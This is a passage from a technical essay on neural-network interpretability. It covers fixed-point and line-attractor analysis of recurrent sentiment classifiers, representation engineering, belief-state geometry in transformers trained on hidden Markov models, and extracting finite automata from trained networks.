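Here the input to $F$ stays constant, usually at zero. Fixed points are the states where $q = 0$. The researcher collects many states that the network visits during its task, and an optimiser adjusts each one to minimise $q$.

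Running the network until it settles would find only the attractors. In the flip-flop neuron with self-weight 2, a simulation never settles at 0, the border between the two memories, unless it starts exactly there. Minimising $q$ from a nearby state finds this point.

The search also finds *slow points*, where $q$ is small but not zero. If that neuron receives a constant input of −0.54, slightly past its limit of −0.533, the positive fixed point no longer exists. But near $h = 0.71$, the state moves by only 0.0036 per step, so a neuron that starts at 0.957 takes about 40 steps to get through this region and lose its bit. A list of exact fixed points would omit this region, which explains the delay.

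The next step is to find out how states behave near each point. The *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at that point, and a small displacement $\delta$ becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one step. Along an eigenvector of $J$, the displacement is simply multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the sizes of the eigenvalues classify the point:

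| Eigenvalues of $J$ | Nearby states | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| All smaller than 1 in size | Return to the point | Attractor |
| Some larger than 1, some smaller | Approach along some directions and leave along others | Saddle |
| All larger than 1 | Move away in every direction | Repeller |
| One very close to 1, the rest smaller | Return to a line and stay where they land on it | Part of a possible line attractor |

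A complex pair of eigenvalues adds rotation, so states spiral in or out. The last row includes the word "possible" because one such point isn't enough to establish a line; the researcher has to find many of them along a curve.

The Jacobian also shows what the network retains of an input. If $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ holds the derivatives with respect to the input, then an input $x$ pushes the state by about $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$. After $k$ more steps without input, this much of the push remains:

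$$J^k J^{\mathrm{inp}} x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x)$$

Each term in the sum is a *mode*. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the push enters the mode, the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ how much survives each step, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ the direction in which the network stores it. The two eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. Take

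$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which stores values along $(1, 0)$. A push of $(0, 1)$ is at right angles to that direction, but it becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $(0.75, 0.25)$, and approaches $(1, 0)$, so the network ends up storing all of it. Someone who looked only at the immediate effect of the input would conclude that the network was about to forget it.

### Reviews on a line

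*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. It studies four kinds of recurrent network, each trained separately on each of three collections of text. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The activity of the LSTM's individual units looks complicated, but two or three dimensions contain about 90% of the variation in its state. Positive words such as "amazing" move the state slightly in one direction, negative words move it the other way, and neutral words barely move it.

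This looked like a *line attractor*, a continuous row of fixed points on which the state's position represents the evidence so far. If so, four things should be true, and the researchers checked each of them:

1. The fixed points should form a line that matches the direction the output layer reads. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, at which a typical unit changed by no more than about 0.0001 per step. They lay along a single curve, and its main direction lined up with the output weights.
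2. Without input, the state should settle on the line quickly and then stay there. From random starting states, it almost stopped moving within a few steps. At the fixed points, nearly all modes faded quickly, while the slowest lasted about 1,000 tokens, much longer than an average review of 175 words.
3. Positive and negative words should have opposite effects on the state. The researchers classified words with a separate, simpler model and computed $J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ for each one. Positive and negative words pushed in opposite directions, and neutral words pushed much less.
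4. The network should convert these pushes into movement along the line. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode pointed along the line at fixed point after fixed point.

The network mostly keeps a running count of positive and negative words. The researchers found nearly the same arrangement across architectures and datasets, although one simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. This is good evidence that describing networks by their states is useful. Unit 12 in one trained network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in another, so lists of the two networks' parts would look unrelated even though both networks count in the same way.

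The explanation is much worse as a replacement for the network. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the Jacobian at the nearest fixed point, the error was about 10% for a single step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch did the task well, only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearised network must have failed because it approximated the LSTM poorly. The line attractor is a convincing explanation of the network, but it has low faithfulness in the sense used for circuits.

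The counting explanation is also incomplete, because a count ignores word order and treats "not bad" as two negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks had another mechanism for negation, since the gated networks did slightly better than a bag-of-words model, which uses only which words occur. On Yelp, the LSTM scored 95.1% and the bag-of-words model 93.4%. But on the IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. The result is a little less impressive because the task hardly requires more than counting.

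*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed up on negation with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor with one eigenvalue very close to 1. It also had faster-fading modes that correspond to the limited reach of the two modifiers. The state description could therefore account for some grammar, but it needed extra dimensions to do so.

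Tasks with more than two classes also need more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still uses fixed-point analysis on recurrent classifiers, and it describes earlier work in which the attractors for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions: a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex has one dimension fewer than the number of classes because only the differences between the classes' scores affect the decision.

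None of these methods explains why "delicious" pushes the state towards the positive end, which depends on the word's embedding and the input weights. The flip-flop neuron has the same gap, since someone else had to supply its clean pulse. Barack and Krakauer accept a similar division in the brain, where ordinary circuits carry input from the senses to Hopfieldian systems and output from those systems to the muscles.

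### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the Hopfieldian view into research on language models. They identify circuit research with the Sherringtonian view and say that such research has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. Their alternative works top-down, starting with concepts such as honesty. They also say that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning, but this overlooks a decade of fixed-point analysis, including the work on sentiment.

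To find a concept, the researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept, record the activations, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. The direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component) is the *reading vector* $v$. They then use $v$ to measure the concept in an activation, strengthen or weaken it, or remove it.

Zou and colleagues tested a vector for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% when scored by the probability they gave each answer. Choosing answers with the vector instead raised the average to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find it. Asking the models directly how true each answer was gave 47%, which is a fairer baseline. The vector still did substantially better, which suggests that the models had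 information about truth that their answers did not reflect.

But a reading vector is a fixed direction in a layer's activations. Finding one involves no update rule, fixed points or basins, and the method doesn't predict where a state will go next. It is the same kind of object as a feature under the linear representation hypothesis, which circuit researchers use every day. Representation engineering therefore adopts the Hopfieldian interest in populations but mostly leaves out how their states change. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that knowing where a network holds some information does not reveal what the network does with it. The sentiment study explains both, because it shows that the network represents sentiment as a position on a line and computes it by accumulating pushes along that line.

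Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits probably cannot explain networks fully, even in principle. They point out that image networks with residual connections keep working after losing a whole layer, and that language models have similar properties. This suggests that successive layers gradually refine one state, which is the idea behind treating a transformer's residual stream as a trajectory. Their claim that the finding is incompatible with circuits is less certain, because a circuit can contain spare parts, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

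Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between *semantic interpretation*, which identifies the properties a model represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which identifies the operations it performs on them. They place circuit research under the second heading, and reading vectors would fall under the first. Their distinction does not match the one from neuroscience, since a line attractor describes both a representation and an operation. They criticise circuit research because several different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well, and because removing random parts sometimes does as much damage as removing the supposed circuit. They also object that researchers had to specify an algorithm before they could find its circuit, but this objection is weaker now because attribution graphs do not require it.

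### When the wiring diagram is complete

The neuroscientific argument rests partly on a shortage of data. Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of neurons and rarely know how those neurons are connected. State-space methods suit such data because, as Barack and Krakauer stress, the trajectory looks the same whichever neurons researchers sample from the population. Researchers studying a trained network know every weight and don't have to sample. He et al. add that researchers can make precise causal changes inside artificial networks and so avoid some of the problems of interpreting brain recordings. A supporter of circuits can reasonably argue that the Hopfieldian view helps neuroscientists work around missing information, which interpretability researchers don't have to do.

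Two more of Barack and Krakauer's arguments lose force outside the brain. The first is that if only individual neurons carry meaning, the thought "snow is white" needs either a single neuron for the whole or separate neurons for its parts, in which case nothing represents the whole. But circuit researchers often use features spread over many neurons. The second is that nobody had described a way to compute by quickly rearranging the connections between nodes, so the nodes in a circuit must do all the computing. But attention rearranges connections this way at every token.

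They also argue more generally that any system of nodes and connections can be described as a point moving through a space, while some systems that move through a space may have no useful description in terms of nodes, so the Hopfieldian view covers more cases. This is true, but it also means that a state-space description is no achievement in itself, and philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions explain anything at all. The sentiment result is valuable because the space turned out to have a simple structure, which nobody could have guaranteed.

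A supporter of dynamical explanations can reply that knowing a network's weights is not enough to explain what it does. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, and He and colleagues cite this as a case where the full map was not enough to explain an animal's behaviour. Davies and Khakzar similarly call neural networks black boxes even though their computation graphs and weights are known, because inspecting these doesn't show what operations the network performs. Dynamical methods also benefit from full access, since computing $q$ and the Jacobian requires the exact update rule, which neuroscientists can only estimate for brains.

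A network's memory can be hard to see in a list of its weights. For example, suppose each of 1,000 neurons receives a thousandth of the activity of every neuron, including itself. Each neuron's next value is then the average of all current values, so the network settles in one step and holds that average indefinitely. Every connection is equally weak, and no neuron has a distinct role. If a researcher deletes one neuron, the stored value shrinks by a thousandth per step, which a short test could easily miss. Testing the parts one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters much to the memory. But if the researcher deletes 100 neurons, the value shrinks by a tenth per step, and only about a third of it is left after ten steps.

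The circuit researcher can answer that neurons were the wrong units. If the average is the unit, the memory is a single node connected to itself with weight 1, and editing that node changes the stored value exactly as expected from the diagram. But to draw this diagram, the researcher first has to find the combination of neurons that the network preserves, and here the eigenvectors of the Jacobian provide it.

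## The case for starting from the beliefs a predictor must track

Circuit and dynamical explanations start from a trained network and work out what it contains, while a third approach starts from the data. If researchers know the process that generates the tokens, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track, then look for it in a network's activations. The approach comes from *computational mechanics*, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

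The data source is usually a *hidden Markov model*, which has a set of hidden states and, at each step, emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This distribution is called the belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that a good predictor has to learn the structure of the source during training, then work out from each new context which state the source is in.

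### A source with two states

Suppose that a source has states A and B. In state A it emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and in state B the reverse. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9. For each token $x$, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state (row) to another (column):

$$T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(b)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

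If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the token $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

If the belief starts at (0.5, 0.5), seeing an "a" gives a probability of 0.80 that the source was in state A when it emitted the token. The source may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.74. A second "a" raises this to 0.835, while a "b" lowers it to 0.433. The sequence "ab" therefore gives 0.433 but "ba" gives 0.567, so a running count like the one in the sentiment networks would not be enough here. An endless run of "a" takes the belief only to 0.872, an attractor of the update rule under that constant input.

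After many tokens, an observer's belief lies between 0.128 and 0.872. An "a" maps this range into the part from 0.397 to 0.872, and a "b" maps it into the part from 0.128 to 0.603, so the two parts overlap and together cover the whole range. But if the source emitted the right label 95% of the time, an "a" would always leave the belief between 0.652 and 0.895, and a "b" between 0.105 and 0.348, so no belief could fall between 0.348 and 0.652. Each new token would also map the whole set of reachable beliefs, including this gap, into a smaller and slightly distorted copy of itself. The gaps would therefore repeat at every scale, and the reachable beliefs would form a fractal even though the source has only two states.

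An ideal predictor must track more than next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues describe a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After "01", the next token is the random bit. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability one half in both cases. If it is 0, an observer who started from "01" knows that another 0 will follow, while one who started from "10" knows that a 1 will. The predictor therefore has to distinguish the two contexts even while they give the same next-token probabilities.

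### A fractal in the residual stream

The best-known experiment uses a source called Mess3, which is close to a three-state version of the example above. Each state persists with probability 0.9, and the token matches the state 85% of the time. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The reachable beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle.

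Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer solely to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They used linear regression to find a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ such that $b \approx Wa + c$, where $a$ is the 64-number residual stream at the final layer and $b$ is the correct belief for the same context. The projected activations reproduced the fractal.

Regression can produce a pattern that the network doesn't contain, so the experiment included several controls. The fit improved gradually over training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the contexts made the regression send every point to the centre of the triangle.

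These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network represents only its next-token prediction, which it needs for its output anyway. In the two-state source, the probability that the next token is "a" equals $0.2 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the probability of state A, so the belief and the next-token prediction contain the same information. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that this is also true of Mess3. Linear regression therefore can't show which of the two a network trained on Mess3 represents, and the fractal alone is weak evidence that the network represents more than its next-token prediction.

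A second source gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, few enough to write the update rule as a finite automaton, and many of them predict the next token identically. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs in the network's representation with the true distances and found an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). Comparing the represented distances with those between next-token predictions gave only 0.31.

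In this case the geometry appeared only when they joined the activations of all layers. They explain that the network can discard a distinction before the output if the distinction doesn't affect the next token. This is plausible, but joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs.

The theory specifies which information a predictor needs, but not the format in which it is stored. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Experiments show that trained transformers do store them linearly. The same paper cites evidence of this geometry in recurrent networks, which is expected if the geometry comes from the data rather than the architecture.

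### Updating without recursion

Bayes' rule works recursively, with each belief depending on the one before. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel and can only add up contributions from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best update would look like under this constraint. Their answer for position $d$ is

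$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $\pi T^{|z_s}$ is the belief after seeing only the token $z_s$, and $T^{\,d-s}$ carries that belief forward to the present. Each token therefore contributes the same correction as it would if it were the only evidence.

In the two-state source, a single "a" raises the probability of A by 0.24. Each further step multiplies this correction by 0.8, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The sum can be compared with the exact belief:

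| Tokens seen | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| ab | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| aa | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| aaa | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The sum works well when the evidence conflicts but overshoots when it agrees. After three agreeing pieces of evidence in a row, the sum is no longer a valid probability, so a later part of the network has to correct it.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this split between attention and the MLP in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention but before the MLP, the activations form a different fractal, which matches the sum. The MLP then warps it into the fractal of correct beliefs. The theory also predicts the head's attention weights and value vectors. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the relevant eigenvalue is $1-3x$. With $x = 0.15$, the weight on a token should be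 multiplied by 0.55 for every step back, whatever the token is, and the measured weights followed this pattern. The value vectors formed three clusters pointing to the corners of a triangle.

The most surprising prediction concerns sources that usually switch state. If the two-state source stayed in the same state with probability 0.1, an "a" would be evidence for a different state depending on whether it appeared an odd or an even number of steps back. The eigenvalue is then negative, so the corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did worse on such versions of Mess3. Transformers with two heads learned the predicted solution, in which the second head's value vectors point in the opposite direction to the first's.

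The match is close only when the token identifies the state with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6. It gets gradually worse outside that range, and the original Mess3 experiment used 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for the MLP's warping. Deeper transformers could in principle carry out the full update, since *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a construction that combines $t$ updates in a binary tree whose depth grows only as $\log t$. The construction shows that such a network can exist, but gives little evidence about whether training finds it.

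### Beliefs about separate parts

Exact beliefs quickly become large as the number of sources grows. Five independent sources with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, so a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. But if the belief about each source is updated using only the observed token and that belief's previous value, the joint belief is always the product of five separate beliefs, which take two numbers each, or ten in total.

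In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several sources or a separate belief about each. They combined the outputs of five sources into a single vocabulary of 432 tokens, so that nothing in a token reveals that it has parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about ten, while the joint belief would need 135. Their main models had only 120 dimensions and could not have held the full joint belief, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When they made the sources slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the models still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

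In these experiments, the belief about each source corresponds to exactly one prediction for its next output. The results therefore show how a network arranges predictive information, but not whether it tracks more than the next token.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to sources that respond to each other's outputs, called agents. An observer's beliefs about two agents stay separate if it sees the outputs of both, but become entangled if it sees only one agent's. When only one agent is visible, the ideal predictor's beliefs in one family of sources spread over about 22 dimensions instead of 8, even though it receives less information. The trained transformers also used more dimensions, rising from 16 on average to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. This increase disappeared when the researchers counted the dimensions needed for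 80% of the variation instead of 95%, but few people would have expected an increase without the theory.

### What an untrained network already contains

A good linear fit, the usual evidence for belief states, can be weak evidence, as Ehrlich and colleagues inadvertently show. In one of their setups, a regression recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.83 before training. An untrained transformer already mixes information about earlier tokens into each position, and the table above suggests that a weighted sum of recent tokens can come fairly close to the right belief. The regression can probably find suitable weights without the transformer being trained.

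*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly reports that when the tokens made the hidden states easy to infer, an untrained transformer revealed nearly the same transitions between states as a trained one. Training gave a clear advantage only when the states were harder to infer.

Shuffling the beliefs doesn't guard against this problem, because shuffled beliefs have no relation to the input, so no network could fit them, trained or not. Comparing the trained network with earlier stages of training is much more useful. In the experiments on interacting agents, training reduced the error of the fit by a factor of 40 to 280, so the networks learned something about the beliefs. But an R² of 0.9 for a trained network means little without the R² for an untrained one.

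Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues took the belief about one agent from another sequence, wrote it into the residual stream, and compared the output with what Bayes' rule predicts for the new combination of beliefs. This *belief patching* closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and the Bayesian prediction. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions. They had to fit the map from beliefs to activations because editing the directions that were best for reading out a belief sometimes had little effect on the output, which is another reason to distrust a good fit.

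Ehrlich and colleagues got the 98% by editing the final layer at the last position, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. The result shows that the output depends on the beliefs in the expected way, but it doesn't test how the earlier layers compute them. The method also failed in two setups that included a different kind of source. In the worst case, the edit left the output further from the target than no edit, and they don't know why.

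### Pretrained language models

The networks discussed so far were small and had been trained on the same source whose beliefs the researchers looked for. Balcells and colleagues gave six pretrained models, including Qwen3.5-9B, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources for the study, so the pretrained models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Regressions on the last 5,000 positions recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

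As with untrained networks, the baselines were high. For three of the four families of sources, beliefs were surprisingly easy to recover even from strings in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. But the fit exceeded its baselines by about as much as the theory predicts, which is better evidence than a good fit alone. The activations contained almost no extra information when next-token probabilities determine the belief. In the other cases, the extra information grew with the predicted amount (correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 in most cases). A general tendency for regression to fit too well would not produce this pattern.

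Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this moved the output to the prediction for the new belief. When they edited earlier layers, later layers sometimes removed the change and restored the original prediction. However, the models were not ideal predictors. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a table based on the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

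Natural text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) therefore uses a known hidden variable with eight states to steer a language model as it writes, then trains a second model on the text. The correct beliefs were linearly readable from the second model. But a control model that had seen all eight states without learning how one follows another scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state from the text, with a small part from the rule for updating beliefs.

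In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model with no planted belief structure. He grouped sparse-autoencoder features that write to similar parts of the residual stream and found 13 candidate groups whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

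Only one candidate also had support from intervention. Its corners seem to stand for text in the first, second and third person, and pushing activations towards a corner changed the generated text accordingly more often than in any other group. This evidence is still shaky, because the group passed the prediction test only near the corners, not in the interior, where a real mixture of possibilities should matter most. An automatic judge also couldn't reliably recognise the supposed second-person text. The other four groups that passed the prediction test never got an intervention test, because their corners couldn't be labelled reliably enough. The search is therefore better evidence that the method is immature than that Gemma lacks belief states.

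### Why this geometry

The belief account derives the Mess3 transformer's attention pattern, three value vectors and second head from the process that generates its training data. The transition probabilities set the rate at which attention decays, the number of hidden states explains why the value vectors form a triangle, and a negative eigenvalue means the model needs a second head. Researchers can work all this out before they train anything. A circuit analysis could find the same features, but only by studying the trained network, and it would have to report them as facts about that network.

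This approach works only if researchers know the source of the data. In the original 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues noted that a hidden Markov model can generate any collection of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. The claim that a language model tracks beliefs about hidden states therefore rules out very little until someone specifies those states. Shai and colleagues also expect that exact beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them. It could do so by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the source, but nobody has yet shown that a pretrained model does this for ordinary text.

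The theory also doesn't explain how the weights compute the beliefs. The update equation can mislead here because it computes each belief from the previous one. In a recurrent network, changing one belief affects all later ones, but in the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, each position computes its belief directly from the tokens, and no later position uses it.

The source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit shows the difference. Suppose a researcher replaces the belief after "01" with the belief after "10", and the next token is a 0. A recurrent network that tracks beliefs should now predict a 1 instead of another 0. A one-layer transformer would still predict another 0, because it computes its prediction from the original tokens. The equation correctly describes how the belief changes from token to token in both networks, but it is the mechanism only in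 the recurrent one. The question is unsettled for large transformers. Balcells and colleagues could edit belief information that goes beyond the next-token prediction, but could not establish whether that information influences predictions at later positions.

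## The case for extracting a finite automaton

If the tokens reveal the hidden state of a source exactly, a predictor's belief puts all its probability on one state. Updating that belief requires only a table that gives the next state for each current state and token. Such a table, together with a starting state and an output for each state, is a finite automaton. According to the symbolic position, the best explanation of a network that has learned a formal rule is the automaton it implements. Unlike an attribution graph, which covers one prompt, an automaton covers strings of every length. Researchers can also run it in place of the network or compare it with the rule they meant to teach. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between today's circuit discovery and the extraction of automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s.

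The usual small example is parity, where the network has to report whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The automaton has two states:

| Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

One neuron can do the same job:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2 s_t h_t), \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the input is 0} \\ -1 & \text{if the input is 1} \end{cases}$$

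This is the flip-flop neuron again, except that the input multiplies the state instead of adding to it. Most early extraction studies used "second-order" networks of this kind. If the neuron starts at 0.1, the string 1011 takes it through −0.197, −0.376, 0.636 and −0.854. The sign gives the parity, and the size approaches 0.957. (A recurrence that is linear in its state needs a negative eigenvalue to change sign this way.) An extraction method has to group the neuron's many values into two states.

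### Dividing up the state space

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits Giles and colleagues (1991, 1992) with the idea of grouping hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state of an automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a 1996 version by Omlin and Giles that divides each dimension of the state space into $q$ equal intervals, forming a grid of cells. The search starts in the cell containing the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, records which cells the network reaches, and repeats this for every new cell. A single sample from each cell determines its transitions and output.

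On the parity neuron, $q = 2$ puts the only boundary at zero and gives the correct automaton. But with $q = 3$, the middle cell runs from −1/3 to 1/3. It contains the starting state, 0.1, and both states that can follow it, 0.197 and −0.197. The search therefore finds no new cell and stops with a one-state automaton that outputs "even" for every input. With $q = 4$, the automaton is correct again.

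A larger $q$ also takes more computation, because the number of cells is $q$ to the power of the number of units. Even $q = 2$ gives about $10^{15}$ cells for a network of 50 units. When Weiss and colleagues tried $q = 2$ on their networks, they could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had over 60,000 states.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) runs random inputs through a trained network and, instead of choosing a grid, links any two hidden states closer than a distance $\varepsilon$. Each linked cluster becomes a candidate state. The method then merges candidates until each state has at most one successor for each symbol. If merging produces a contradiction, it halves $\varepsilon$ and restarts. For the parity neuron, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would link everything into one cluster with both "even" and "odd" as outputs. At 0.25 there would be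 four clusters, two positive and two negative, which would merge into the correct two states. The paper reports that the extracted machine stops changing once there are enough samples, although transitions absent from the samples remain undefined.

### Questioning the network

Weiss and colleagues start from the network's answers instead. They use L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a string the automaton misclassifies. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known, but *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*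 (2024) notes that L\* can use these queries to find the smallest automaton in polynomial time.

With the parity neuron as teacher, L\* begins with the empty string, which is even. It then queries "0", which is also even, and "1", which is odd and so needs a new state. Next, "10" is odd and "11" is even, so both fit existing states. Every state now has a transition for every symbol, and L\* constructs the two-state automaton as its hypothesis.

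Nobody can check a proposal against infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare it with a second, rough automaton built from regions of the hidden state space. At first there is just one region, and the comparison goes as follows:

1. Both automata read the same strings. After a 1, the proposed automaton has moved to Odd, while the rough one is still in its only region.
2. One region can't correspond to two different states, so at least one automaton is wrong. The network settles the matter. It answers "even" for the empty string and "odd" for "1", as L\* predicted, so the region is too coarse.
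3. The method splits the region midway between the two conflicting hidden states, 0.1 and −0.197, which puts the boundary near −0.05.
4. The comparison starts again and finds no conflict, so the method accepts the proposal.

If the network had contradicted L\* in the second step, the string would have gone back to L\* as a counterexample. The two automata can agree without either matching the network, since both could be wrong in the same way.

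Extraction worked quickly on networks that had learned their language well. Weiss and colleagues trained seven networks on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages, one of which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s. They recovered every grammar in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments on random automata, 36 extractions recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

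Extraction was informative even when it failed to produce a good automaton. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", so it had not learned the intended rule. But the last complete automaton the method produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, so it did not show what the network had learned instead.

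### How small does the automaton have to be?

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that any recurrent network with $D$ units of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with at most $2^{kD}$ states. For 100 units of 32 bits, the bound is about $10^{963}$. Every real recurrent network is therefore a finite automaton, but knowing this helps explain a network's behaviour only if a small automaton behaves the same way.

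Sometimes no small finite automaton can describe a network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, discuss recurrent networks that learn languages no finite automaton can recognise, such as those that require unlimited counting. Balanced parentheses are an example, because any number of brackets may be open at once. When Weiss and colleagues applied L\* to networks trained on this language, each automaton handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. An explanation that needs another state for every level doesn't capture the fact that the network counts. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which suit nested languages better because they read branching structures.

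Another solution is to extract a program, which can have variables. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a system that does this automatically. It finds a small recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its hidden states into clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, MIPS labels them with integers, and if their number is a power of two, it can label them with bits. It then looks for short formulas that reproduce the transitions and writes them as Python code.

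For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds in base two using the carrying method that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then proved, with some manual work, that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing on examples could not establish.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including running parity. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when it had to infer each rule from example lists, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The success rate is more informative about interpretability than this comparison, because the benchmark includes only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. Extraction therefore failed on almost half the tasks despite a perfect network for each. MIPS recovered addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, even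 though the largest of these automata has only eight states. Michaud and colleagues attribute failures to noisy or strongly nonlinear hidden states, and to networks that compute with continuous quantities, as in the task of tracking the most frequent number.

### Fool's gold

In the 1990s, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued that extraction can produce an automaton even when the network contains nothing like one. Two states of an automaton count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Grouping hidden states by how close they are now can break this rule, because in some systems nearby states soon separate.

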